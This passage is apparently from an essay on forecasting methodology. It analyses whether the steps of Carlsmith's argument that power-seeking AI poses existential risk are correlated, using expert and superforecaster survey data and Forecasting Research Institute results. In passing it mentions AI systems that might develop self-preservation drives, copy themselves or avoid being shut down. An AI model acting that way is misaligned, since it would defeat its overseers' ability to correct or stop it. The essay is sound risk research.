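The author called the method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". For example, AGI might come from copying a human brain in software, which would affect both when it arrives and how hard it is to give it human values, so drawing those two answers separately would be wrong. The author had tried a correction and did not think the problem was fatal, but thought fixing it would take a better statistician.

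The essay's author also tried merging steps that might really be one. Perhaps any AGI that people deploy will gain access to powerful resources, and perhaps permanent disempowerment is always an existential catastrophe. Using four steps instead of six made very low totals somewhat rarer but hardly changed the geometric mean. The author later cited this as evidence that correlation between some of the steps doesn't change the main conclusion.

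The check is weaker than it looks. Merging two steps keeps each person's answers to those two together, but the author still drew the four remaining answers from different people, so links between those four had no effect. The geometric mean is also a poor way to detect correlation. The geometric mean of all the totals is a root of the product of every answer in the survey, regardless of which answers belong to the same person. The author used odds, for which this is still nearly true when the totals are low.

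In the discussion under the essay, the author posted a table of correlations between respondents' answers to the six steps. More of the correlations were statistically significant than chance would explain, and more were positive than negative. Most of the correlation involved how hard it is to build safe AI. The author accepted this as some evidence that respondents were generally optimistic or pessimistic, but still considered independence a reasonable assumption.

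With 42 people, however, a correlation has to reach about 0.30 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and weaker correlations can raise the total a lot when they hold across every step. The reader who gave a 20% chance to Nora or Paul being right about everything has a correlation of exactly 0.2 between any two steps. A survey of 42 people would usually miss a correlation that size between any particular pair of steps, yet across six steps it raises her total from 1.6% to 6.6%.

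The author's count of very low answers also points to dependence. Of the 42 respondents, who gave six answers each, five gave exactly one answer below 10%, two gave two, two gave three and one gave four, making 19 such answers. If those 19 had fallen at random, about 13 people would be expected to have exactly one and 0.3 to have three or more, but the actual numbers were five and three.

### Putting the respondents back together

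At another commenter's suggestion, the author ran a direct test, multiplying each real respondent's own six answers and comparing the results with the synthetic totals.

| | Synthetic forecasters | Real respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Plain mean | 9.6% | 17.3% |

Scrambling the respondents had cut the plain mean by nearly half.

Both columns use the same answers to the same questions, so the average at each step is the same. They differ only in how the answers are grouped into people, which isolates the worldview effect. If the answers to different steps were unrelated, scrambling them would make no systematic difference to the plain mean. The 17.3% comes from multiplying each person's answers together and then averaging the results. The 9.6% is, apart from random variation, the result of averaging the answers at each step and then multiplying those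 averages. The author confirmed this when a third commenter asked for the product of the six plain averages, which came to 9.7% and can be calculated without the 5,000 simulations.

Scrambling lowers the mean because it spreads the low answers across more forecasters. Only 10 of the 42 real respondents (24%) gave any answer below 10%. After scrambling, at least 37% of the synthetic forecasters would have one, because a very sceptical person's low answers would be split among several forecasters and lower several totals instead of one.

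The effect in the survey is much smaller than the seventeenfold gap for Nora and Paul. Nearly everybody surveyed agreed that there would be strong incentives to build AGI, and few respondents gave answers as uniform as those of the two invented people. The author estimated that correlation might be lowering the result by about 50%. The author did not think this was clearly small enough to ignore, but considered it tolerable in a field where estimates differ by a factor of ten or more.

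The size of the gap is uncertain because some respondents skipped questions. The synthetic method drew only from the answers that existed, but a real respondent's product may be missing a step. If the calculation passes over the blank, it treats that step as certain, so someone who wrote 50% five times and skipped the sixth question gets 3.1% instead of the 1.6% that a sixth 50% would give. That would inflate the figure for real respondents. Leaving these people out would avoid this, but the two columns would then be based on different sets of answers. A cleaner test would use only people who answered all six questions, in both columns.

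The sample is also small. One person who answered 99% at every step has a total of 94%, which adds 2.2 points to the average of 42 people. Three or four such respondents could account for the whole gap between the two plain means. A simulation could show how easily chance could produce a mean of 17.3% by shuffling the answers among the 42 people thousands of times and counting how often the mean reached that level.

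The real respondents' totals also cast doubt on the essay's claim that people's answers were consistent. The author compared respondents' average direct estimate of 23.2% with the 18.7% obtained by multiplying the average answers for each step. But multiplying each person's own answers and then taking the same kind of average of the products gives 2.3%, a tenth of the direct figure. Part of the difference arises because the author replaced answers of 0% with 1%. Someone who wrote 0% for three steps and for the total would then have a direct estimate of 1% and a product of less than one in a million.

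### Insight or shared error

The commenter who proposed the test also asked whether the correlation should be kept or removed. If people who fear one step also fear the others because they have noticed something about AI that affects every step, the correlation is informative, and 17.3% is the better summary of the survey. If they are just pessimistic by temperament or tend to pick large numbers, the correlation reflects an error repeated at every step, and scrambling should remove it.

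The answers alone can't show whether a respondent is gloomy or perceptive, since either kind of person may write the same six numbers. Outside evidence might help. If the respondents who gave high numbers for AI also gave high numbers for unrelated chains of events, such as the steps to a trade war, that would suggest a habit. Evidence of insight would be that people who had been right about the early steps were later right about the next ones more often than others were.

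Without such evidence, someone might give the two explanations even odds. The rule for averaging totals applies to explanations too, so their estimate would be half of 17.3% plus half of 9.7%, or 13.5%.

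## Do people who fear one step fear the others?

The survey for *'Dissolving' AI Risk* gave some evidence that people who fear one of the six steps tend to fear the others. Shuffling answers between respondents nearly halved the average total risk estimate, though blank answers left the size of the effect uncertain. The reviewers of Carlsmith's report are a smaller group, but each reviewer's answers are public.

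### Nine reviewers of Carlsmith's report

Open Philanthropy asked outside readers to review Carlsmith's draft and give their own probabilities for his six steps. Carlsmith published twelve reviews in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), two of which he added in 2022 and 2023. An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public. Nine of the twelve reviewers gave a number for every step. The table shows the estimates of three of these nine, then averages all nine in two ways.

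| | 1. Can be built | 2. Strong incentives | 3. Safety much harder | 4. Trillion-dollar failures | 5. Humanity loses power | 6. Existential catastrophe | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 43.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% |
| Average of all nine | 61.9% | 67.2% | 52.2% | 57.6% | 53.3% | 83.8% | 5.6% |
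| Average with reweighting | 61.9% | 64.1% | 61.6% | 66.1% | 73.7% | 94.0% | 11.2% |

The last two rows are new calculations from Carlsmith's table, because he did not average the reviewers' numbers. The product of averages is 5.6%, and the average of products is 11.2%, twice as much.

The last row's 11.2% comes from treating the reviewers as nine worldviews with equal starting weights and reweighting them after each step. By the fifth step, humanity losing power, Kokotajlo's weight has grown from 11% to 32%. Eli Lifland, the next most worried of the nine, has 27%. Kokotajlo puts the chance of that step at 95% and Lifland puts it at 80%, so the average rises from 53% to 74%. This is the largest difference between the two rows at any step.

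Kokotajlo's and Lifland's estimates together make up almost three quarters of the average of products. The two later worked together at the AI Futures Project, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than agreement between two strangers. But the gap between the two calculations doesn't depend on their estimates alone.

| Reviewers included | Average of products | Product of averages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
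| All nine | 11.2% | 5.6% | 2.0 |
| Without Kokotajlo | 7.1% | 4.0% | 1.8 |
| Without Kokotajlo and Lifland | 3.9% | 2.8% | 1.4 |
| Without David Thorstad, the least worried | 12.6% | 7.8% | 1.6 |
| With Soares added | 17.7% | 7.8% | 2.3 |

The nine exclude Soares because he gave three numbers instead of six. The last row splits each of his two 95% figures evenly over the steps that figure covers. If any one of the nine is left out, the ratio stays between 1.6 and 2.4, but the average of products ranges from 3.9% to 17.7%. The table is therefore fairly consistent evidence that reviewers who fear one step tend to fear the others, but a poor guide to how likely a catastrophe is.

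The first step is also more certain now than when the reviewers answered. If we treat it as certain and keep their other answers unchanged, the average of products is 16.0% and the product of averages is 9.0%. Also giving more weight to the reviewers who had thought the first step likely would give 18.1%.

### Could it be chance?

Randomly reassigning the nine answers at each step among the reviewers breaks any link between one person's answers at different steps. Across all possible reassignments, the average of products has a mean of 5.6% and a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. The real figure is about four standard deviations above that mean, so random matching is unlikely to explain it.

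At the opposite extreme, one reviewer gets the highest answer at every step, another gets the second highest, and so on. The average of products would then be about 17%. The real reviewers are roughly halfway between having unrelated answers and ranking in the same order every time.

AronT had already looked for the pattern in 2023, using a correlation matrix. The correlation between two questions is positive when people who give high answers to one tend to give high answers to the other. AronT found positive correlations for 13 of the 15 possible pairs of the six steps. If each correlation were equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the rest, there would be only a 0.4% chance of 13 or more being positive.

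AronT told readers to put almost no trust in that figure. The 15 coefficients are not independent, because every step appears in five of the pairs. A small chance of seeing the data if the steps are unrelated also doesn't imply a small chance that they are unrelated. And AronT wondered whether the post would have included the matrix if it had shown the opposite. Another problem is that AronT included Soares by splitting his figures evenly, which gave him answers above 97% at five steps in a row and raised the correlations among those steps.

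Leaving Soares out weakens the pattern only a little. Among the nine reviewers who answered everything, 12 of the 15 correlations are positive. The strongest, 0.91, is between the difficulty of building safe systems and the chance that humanity loses power. One extreme reviewer can create a correlation in a group of nine, and Thorstad put those two steps at 0.1% and 0.5%, but the correlation is still 0.86 without him. AronT had traced this pair to a general expectation of abrupt change.

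None of these checks deals with how the reviewers were chosen. If an organiser seeks out people with a wide range of overall views, the steps can appear linked even when they are unrelated in the wider population. Suppose a quarter of all experts fear both of two steps, a quarter fear only the first, a quarter fear only the second and a quarter fear neither. Knowing an expert's view of one step then doesn't help predict their view of the other. But if the organiser recruits only the experts who are most and least worried overall, the sample contains only people who fear both steps or neither, so everyone in it who fears one step also fears the other.

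Volunteering can bias a sample in the other direction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, warns that experts who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their field as a whole. If thorough sceptics stay away, the remaining experts differ less from each other, and the correlation between their answers will usually look weaker than it is across the whole field. Answers from nine reviewers can therefore show that these fears are linked among people who have studied the argument closely, but can't establish how strong the link is among experts in general.

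### Where the pattern breaks

Some reviewers were far more worried about one step than another. Anonymous 1, a software engineer on an AI research team, gave 90% to the first step and 80% to safety being much harder, but only 10% to failures costing a trillion dollars. This reviewer expected smaller accidents to alert people in time to prevent the large ones. The reviewer gave 90% to the next step, perhaps by the same reasoning, because failures on that scale would mean people had already ignored the warnings. Leaving this reviewer out raises the ratio from 2.0 to 2.4, more than leaving out anyone else does.

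Thorstad, a philosopher, gave 75% to the first step, 98% to the last, and close to 0% to the third and fifth. His overall estimate is about two in ten million. His answers are close to what the separate-questions view predicts, because he strongly doubts particular steps but is not generally reluctant to give high probabilities.

People who gave the first step a higher probability tended to give the second a lower one. Garfinkel and Leopold Aschenbrenner were the most doubtful that anyone would be able to build the systems by 2070, at 30% and 25%, yet both gave 80% to strong incentives. Thorstad and Anonymous 1 were much more confident about the first step and less confident about the second. The correlation between the two steps is −0.43, so the product of their averages, 41.6%, is slightly higher than the average of their products, 39.7%. One possible reason is that people who think capable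 AI is easy to build also expect specialised tools to be easy to build, which would leave less need for systems that plan. With nine people, though, a correlation of that size could easily be chance.

David Wallace, a philosopher of physics who answered every step except the last, described how one step could make another less likely. He suspected that understanding how to build planning systems is closely connected with understanding their goals. If he is right, the people who build such systems must have learned how goals work, so the systems are more likely to be safe. A forecaster who estimated the difficulty of safety without assuming the systems had been built would then overestimate it. The argument fails if developers can produce planning systems by training them without understanding the result. Wallace doubted that anything as crude as training data would supply an AI's goals.

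Wallace's view makes the first and third steps negatively dependent within his own worldview, but it can make them positively dependent for a reader who is unsure whether he is right. If building these systems requires deep understanding, they will probably take a long time to arrive and will be easier to make safe when they do. Wallace gave the first step 10% and the third 30%, both below the averages of the other nine. The reader should therefore give both steps lower probabilities if Wallace is right than if he is wrong, which produces a positive covariance. His 30% already accounts for the understanding that the systems' arrival would imply, but the reader still has to give his view less weight if the systems arrive early.

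He broke the pattern at the later steps, where he was among the more worried. He gave a 95% probability to trillion-dollar failures and 75% to a permanent loss of human control.

### Tools and agents

A larger survey found links between beliefs about different parts of the problem. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5, and described two worldviews. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that humans can always switch them off if they misbehave, and that warnings of catastrophe are generally overstated. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent tend to expect drives towards self-preservation and control to emerge, and think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

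Those statements are relevant to several of Carlsmith's steps. Whether AI will have goals matters for the second and third, and whether people can switch it off matters for the fifth. A statement relevant to the first step, that AI able to outdo the best human scientists is too far away to worry about, was also strongly correlated with other beliefs. Some of the correlations are less informative, because anyone who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely will tend to call the warnings overstated, whichever step they doubt.

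Field found the two worldviews by grouping statements that had correlations of at least 0.25 with each other. This method groups statements rather than people, so experts spread evenly along a single line from calm to worried could produce the same correlations as two separate camps. The camps also overlap. Before reading the short texts Field gave them, 43% of respondents agreed that the risks are overstated and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% must have agreed with both, although Field assigned the statements to opposite worldviews.

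The averages by profession are similarly mixed. Safety researchers gave an average of 1.3 to the claim that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, against 2.9 for academics. They were also much less inclined to agree that advanced AI is too far away to worry about, at 1.9 against 3.2. But they were only slightly more inclined to expect self-preservation drives, at 3.7 against 3.4. The sample included at most ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted responded, and he acknowledged that those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to do so.

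He also found that experts who knew fewer AI safety terms were more likely to see AI as a tool. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, agreed that people can always turn off an AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggested that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the arguments than from rejecting them. But worry could also lead people to read about safety in the first place. The correlation reflects insight if reading the arguments improves people's judgement, but may be a shared error if worried people mostly read each other.

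### What divided the worried and the sceptical

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project brought together well-informed people from both sides for eight weeks, long enough to test some explanations of their disagreement. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate prediction records, and the other two were AI experts. The eleven worried participants were all experts, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The worried group's median estimate of the risk fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to growing attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4, rather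 than to the sceptics' arguments.

Misunderstanding explained little of the gap, since each group could summarise the other's case. Differing near-term predictions explained little of it either. The participants looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find systems able to copy themselves and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average.

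This limits how much a reader can reweight the two groups after seeing the early steps. If she is unsure which group to trust, she can learn only from events to which the groups gave different probabilities, or from events that one group considers much stronger evidence than the other does. If the groups' forecasts up to 2030 are similar, she will be almost as unsure then as she is now.

The two groups disagreed more about the longer term. They differed on how soon AI will far exceed humans in every relevant area, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society will respond to the danger. These questions fall at different points in Carlsmith's chain, as we would expect if a worldview shapes the answers to many steps. But the institute chose participants because they disagreed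 strongly about the total, and that selection may have produced some of this pattern, as in the example of experts with the highest and lowest totals.

The worried group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps of logic, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help much in predicting the future. A person's attitude to theory could shift their answer at every step, even if they have no special knowledge of AI.

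When the researchers asked about the next thousand years and included large falls in population or well-being, even the sceptics' median estimate was 30%, compared with 40% for the worried group. The groups differed mostly about timing. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Since each of Carlsmith's steps has to happen by 2070, someone who believes the world changes slowly can give several steps a lower probability for that one reason. Some of the dependence between the steps might disappear without the deadline.

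The institute did not ask how the participants' short-term questions were correlated, though it presumed they were. For example, if METR finds power-seeking systems, it is more likely that AI can write and deploy other AI by itself. The researchers also noted that people within each group disagreed about which dangers were most likely, so even these two groups are less uniform than Nora and Paul.

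*Why They Disagree* (2025) classifies the premises in arguments about AI. In the debate over existential risk, 40% of the root disagreements were about causal models (what leads to what), 26% were about forecasts, and 11% were about values. A disagreement about causes is more likely to affect several steps than a disagreement about one date or number, but the percentages don't show how often it does.

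### Linked questions in 2026

The most direct test would be to ask many people about an early step and about what follows if it happens, then compare each person's two answers. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used this design for economic outcomes in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They asked respondents how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress was by 2030, and what would happen to measures such as economic growth and employment in each case. The respondents included 69 economists, 52 specialists in AI industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026).

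The economists disagreed about how fast AI would advance. A quarter gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about how highly capable AI would affect the economy explained more of the variation in the economists' long-run forecasts. Forecasts also varied much less between professional groups, such as economists and AI specialists, than within them.

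By the two-step identity, the product of averages is too low only if people disagree about both the pace of AI progress and its effects, and those who expect faster progress tend to expect larger effects. One source of disagreement can dominate whether or not the two beliefs are correlated in this way. Some of the answers were also inconsistent. For between 11% and 21% of the economists, depending on the question, no possible outcomes in the slower scenarios could reconcile their forecast for rapid progress with their forecast for the economy overall. Such errors can create or hide a correlation between a person's answers. The forecasts also concern growth and employment, which are very different from an existential catastrophe.

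Another panel answered questions closer to the steps in AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey that asked the same people when they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) and whether AI would be good for the United States over the next 20 years. If AGI arrives this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Yet 70% of the superforecasters expected AI's overall effect to be positive, compared with 58% of the experts. So the group that expected AGI slightly sooner was also more hopeful. But the three-year difference is small, and the superforecasters who expect AGI soonest could still be the most worried members of their group. To find out, the institute would have to compare each panellist's date with that panellist's view of the effects.

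## Do forecasters condition far enough?

Multiplying the step probabilities works if forecasters raise their estimates for later steps enough when they suppose the earlier ones have happened. One way to check is to ask a forecaster for the overall probability directly and compare it with the product of their step probabilities. If the direct estimate is much higher, the step probabilities might be too low.

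### Superforecasters on Carlsmith's six steps

Twenty-one superforecasters from the forecasting company Good Judgment reviewed Carlsmith's report in September 2022 and estimated the probability of each of his six steps. They worked alone at first, then discussed the questions on a shared platform. Other superforecasters joined them, and everyone could revise their answers until May 2023. Carlsmith published the medians from both rounds.

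| Step | Carlsmith, 2021 | Panel, September 2022 | Panel, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Can be built | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Safety much harder | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| **Product of the six** | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
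| **Stated total** | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three steps and much less worried about the last three. In May 2023, their medians for the six steps multiplied to about 0.2%, but their median for the whole argument was 1%. Even the first five medians multiply to only 0.5%. No single person could consistently hold all these estimates, because six things can't be more likely to happen together than the first five of them.

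This gap may not be a sign of poor conditioning, because it was reversed in September, when the product of the medians was three times the median total. If the gap measured conditioning, the panel would have gone from conditioning too much to conditioning too little in eight months.

The more likely explanation is that multiplying the median estimates for each step doesn't necessarily give the median total. Suppose three forecasters give two steps 90% and 20%, 20% and 90%, and 20% and 20%. Their totals are 18%, 18% and 4%, so the median total is 18%, but the medians for the steps are both 20%, which multiply to 4%. If they instead give 80% and 10%, 10% and 80%, and 80% and 80%, the median total is 8%, but the medians for the steps multiply to 64%. All of these forecasters multiplied correctly, and the gap appears only because the median for each question can come from a different person.

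The last step, whether losing power to AI would be an existential catastrophe, also lowers the product for a reason unrelated to conditioning. Carlsmith regards this question as largely a matter of philosophy and ethics, and was less inclined to defer to superforecasters about it. Replacing their 40% with his 95% raises the product for May 2023 from 0.2% to 0.5%.

### One forecaster at a time

Comparing each forecaster's total with the same person's steps avoids the problem with medians. The survey described the multiple-stage fallacy and asked the superforecasters whether the figure they got by multiplying differed significantly from the one they would have given directly.

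In the September round, 17 of the 21 gave a usable number for every step and a clear total. For 13 of them, the total is the product of the six numbers, apart from rounding. The same is true of eight of the nine earlier reviewers who gave a number for every step. Most of these people probably calculated their totals instead of judging them separately, so we can't tell from the agreement how well they conditioned.

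That leaves five people whose totals differ from their products:

| Forecaster | Product of the six steps | Stated total |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecaster, AI expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% |
| Superforecaster, AI expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% |
| Superforecaster, non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% |
| Superforecaster, non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 43.5% | 65% |

Four of the five gave a total above their product, as critics of the method would expect. But the two largest gaps may come from a misreading. Expert 4 gave 5% for both the fifth step, humanity losing power, and the total, and expert 9 gave 15% for both. They may have given the overall probability of the fifth step instead of its probability given the earlier steps. If so, their 5% and 15% already include the chance that the earlier steps fail, and multiplying by the probabilities of those steps counts that chance twice. This error would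 make the product far too low whatever the forecaster thought about rival worldviews.

Kokotajlo's gap is harder to explain that way. He gave the first step 77%, and his probabilities for the other five multiply to 57%. To reach 65% through the six steps, those five would have to multiply to 84%, so they would have to average about 97% each instead of 89%. Soares thinks people fail to make this kind of increase, and Kokotajlo's review also raised the multiple-stage fallacy.

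Some of the 21.5 points may instead come from catastrophes that bypass a step, since reviewers could give an overall estimate without deriving it from the premises. Eli Lifland's steps, for example, multiply to 30%, which is also his stated total for Carlsmith's argument, but he put the chance of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35–40%. One route he thought the premises missed was deploying systems that don't look attractive to deploy. If other routes added ten points for Kokotajlo too, about half of his gap would remain.

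Soares estimated 77% using three steps and 69% using six. Missing routes explain less of this difference, because both versions leave out nearly the same routes. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the whole difference comes from the two places where he split one step into several, and each split lowered his probability by about five points.

The superforecasters' answers are a second test of whether people who fear one step also fear the others. Among the 20 who gave a number for every step, the average of products is 1.5% and the product of averages is 0.9%. But most of that gap comes from non-expert 6, who was certain of both the third and fourth steps. Without that person, the figures are 0.71% and 0.70%. Carlsmith's nine reviewers showed a clear gap whichever one was left out, so this panel resembles Nora and Paul much less than the reviewers do.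 But if some of the superforecasters misread the later questions, there could be a real link between the steps that doesn't show up in their answers.

### Why a direct estimate may be too high

Comparing the product with a direct estimate shows an error in the product only if the direct estimate is roughly right. The direct estimate may be too high, since psychologists have good evidence that people overestimate the chance that several things will all happen.

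In an experiment Maya Bar-Hillel reported in *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* (1973), people chose between two bets. One was on drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. The other was on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back after each draw. The single draw is slightly more likely to win (50% against 48%), but most people preferred the seven draws.

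They made the opposite mistake about events that need only one success. Drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red has a 52% chance, yet most people preferred a single draw with a 50% chance. The usual explanation is that people start from the probability of one draw and adjust it too little for the number of draws.

Nora gives each of six steps 90%, so her total should be 53%. If she guesses the total directly, the 90% may pull her guess upwards, and she will then think that multiplying made her estimate too low. Kokotajlo's direct total of 65% fits this explanation as well as it fits poor conditioning, because most of his step probabilities were 90% or higher and 65% lies between them and the product of all his steps.

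But Bar-Hillel's participants knew what was in each bag. Suppose they had thought the second bag was equally likely to be entirely red or only 80% red. The chance of a red marble on one draw would still be 90%, but the chance of seven in a row would be 60%, so the run of seven would have been the better bet. People who judge a long chain to be more likely than the product of its steps' probabilities may therefore be misjudging known odds, or they may be responding reasonably to uncertainty about something that affects every step. Someone asked directly about AI risk may be doing either.

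A plausible story adds to the problem. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a test of professional forecasters at a 1982 conference. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that the two countries would suspend relations. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, because it requires the suspension and an invasion as well. Yet the typical estimate was 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, and 0.14% for the suspension.

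The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to imagine. An account in which companies race, tests miss the danger and governments react too late may likewise make an AI catastrophe easier to imagine. People who have just read such an account, even professional forecasters, are unlikely to judge its total probability well by instinct.

Breaking a question into parts doesn't reliably help either. In *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong gave 280 people ten estimation problems. Some people estimated the answer directly, while others estimated several parts and multiplied them. Multiplying gave more accurate answers when the quantity was very large and people knew little about it, but often gave worse answers for more ordinary quantities. These problems had known answers, and the parts were facts about the present. Nobody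 had to imagine that one part had come true before estimating the next, which is the hardest part of using Carlsmith's method.

When a direct estimate is higher than the product, the product may be too low, the direct estimate may be too high, or both may be true. For someone in Kokotajlo's position, the best answer could easily lie between 43.5% and 65%.

### What happened as the early steps came true

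A better test is to wait for an early step to happen. Carlsmith gave his first step 65% and the whole argument 5.1%, so his probability of catastrophe given the first step was

5.1% / 65% = 7.9%

If the first step happens, his estimate should rise to about 7.9%. If it rises to 15% instead, either the step happened in an unusually alarming way or he conditioned too little in his original estimate. Over many forecasters and steps, alarming and reassuring surprises should roughly balance. So if estimates usually rise further than the original ones imply, forecasters have probably been conditioning too little.

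Carlsmith's change of mind is some evidence of this. If he had become certain of the first two steps without changing his other estimates, his total would have risen to 9.9%. But he went above 10% in May 2022, when neither step was certain, so he had probably become more worried about the later steps too. He had also read Soares's criticism and other reviews by then, and those could have changed his mind without any news about AI.

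In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from 169 specialists and superforecasters, and AI has since advanced much faster than many of them expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares some of these predictions with what happened. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Across this and three other measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists gave them 24.6%.

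The specialists had also been more worried. Their median probability that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 was 12%, compared with about 2% for the superforecasters. A reader who trusted both groups equally would have started at about 7%. If she counts the four results as one surprise, to which the specialists gave a probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%, her weight on the specialists rises to 72% and her estimate rises to 9.2%.

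A single unexpected fact, that AI was advancing quickly, explains all four results. If she counted each result as a separate surprise, she would repeat the mistake with the jelly beans. The odds would then be about 65 to 1 in the specialists' favour, and her estimate would be close to 12%.

There are also reasons to move less than this. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the long-term risks. That comparison used all 38 questions with known answers, including questions about climate technology and weapons, so it doesn't show whether people who were right about AI were more worried. But the climate technology questions suggest another explanation for the specialists' success. The specialists predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million.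 The true figure was about 0.01 million. If specialists generally expect rapid progress in their own fields, they will look perceptive whenever a field does advance rapidly.

Reweighting can also lower an estimate. Carlsmith noted that if high numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, their low numbers should make him at least somewhat less worried. He moved his estimate a little toward theirs, but doubted that their record on short-term questions carried over to long-term ones. A commenter under his post who had taken part in the tournament also doubted that most of the superforecasters had engaged deeply with the arguments. The commenter recalled that "barely any arguing happened" in at least one group.

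Later forecasts have sometimes been much closer. Epoch AI, a research group, compared forecasts of AI progress in 2025 with the results. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best result was 40.7%. The main exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the forecast was 20 points too low. People who are no longer surprised by AI progress have less reason to change their view of its consequences.

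### Did estimates of the risk rise too?

Superforecasters have moved towards earlier dates for AGI. In May 2023, the panel that reviewed Carlsmith's report gave a 12% chance of AGI by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Those forecasts imply a median date of around 2060 if AGI arrives this century. Three years later, the median superforecaster on the Forecasting Research Institute's own panel gave 2047. Specialists and superforecasters on that panel had also raised their expectations of AI's impact over nine months. But expecting a larger impact doesn't mean expecting a catastrophe, and most of those superforecasters thought AI would be good for the United States.

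The evidence on risk itself is less clear. The sceptics in the institute's 2023 project barely changed their estimates, but they gave them before most of these surprises. In May and June 2026, the institute asked its panel about the same outcome as in the tournament, the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years because of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the specialists' median probabilities for two scenarios:

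| By the end of | If AI progress is slow to 2030 | If AI progress is rapid to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The rapid scenario, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, assumes at least as much as Carlsmith's first step. The specialists clearly condition on progress, since their estimate for 2100 is five times as high when they assume rapid progress. But even then their estimate is 10%, slightly below the 12% that specialists in the tournament gave in 2022 without assuming anything about progress.

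This is not what we would expect if the same people had been steadily giving more weight to the worried view. But the tournament's figure came from only 30 specialists, while the later panel also includes economists, policy researchers and people from industry. If the later group was a less worried mix of people, that could hide a rise in each person's estimate.

The panel's reasons also suggest that the fivefold increase mostly does not come from reweighting the worldviews. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. This causal link holds within each worldview, so someone certain that Paul was right could accept it. Reweighting would raise the estimate further.

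The panel thinks smaller AI disasters are likely. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes an event killing at least 50 people or costing at least $100 billion by 2050 at 70%, above the specialists' 62%. Some forecasters thought that such events would lead governments to impose protections before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report likewise gave only a 5% chance that a trillion dollars of damage would lead to a permanent loss of power. Forecasters may give a low number for that step because they failed to imagine the earlier ones, or because they imagined them and concluded, as Paul would, that people would respond.

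To separate the two, researchers would need to ask the same people the same questions before and after an early step comes true. METR (2025) and the institute ran a pilot that could provide the first half of this test. They asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how much AI progress would accelerate, and how this would affect society, if AI systems achieved certain hypothetical results. If one of those results occurs, the researchers can ask the same 18 people again. Comparing the two sets of answers would show how far the participants had conditioned in advance, provided that the researchers also record what else the participants learned in the meantime.

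## Which way of averaging fits rival worldviews

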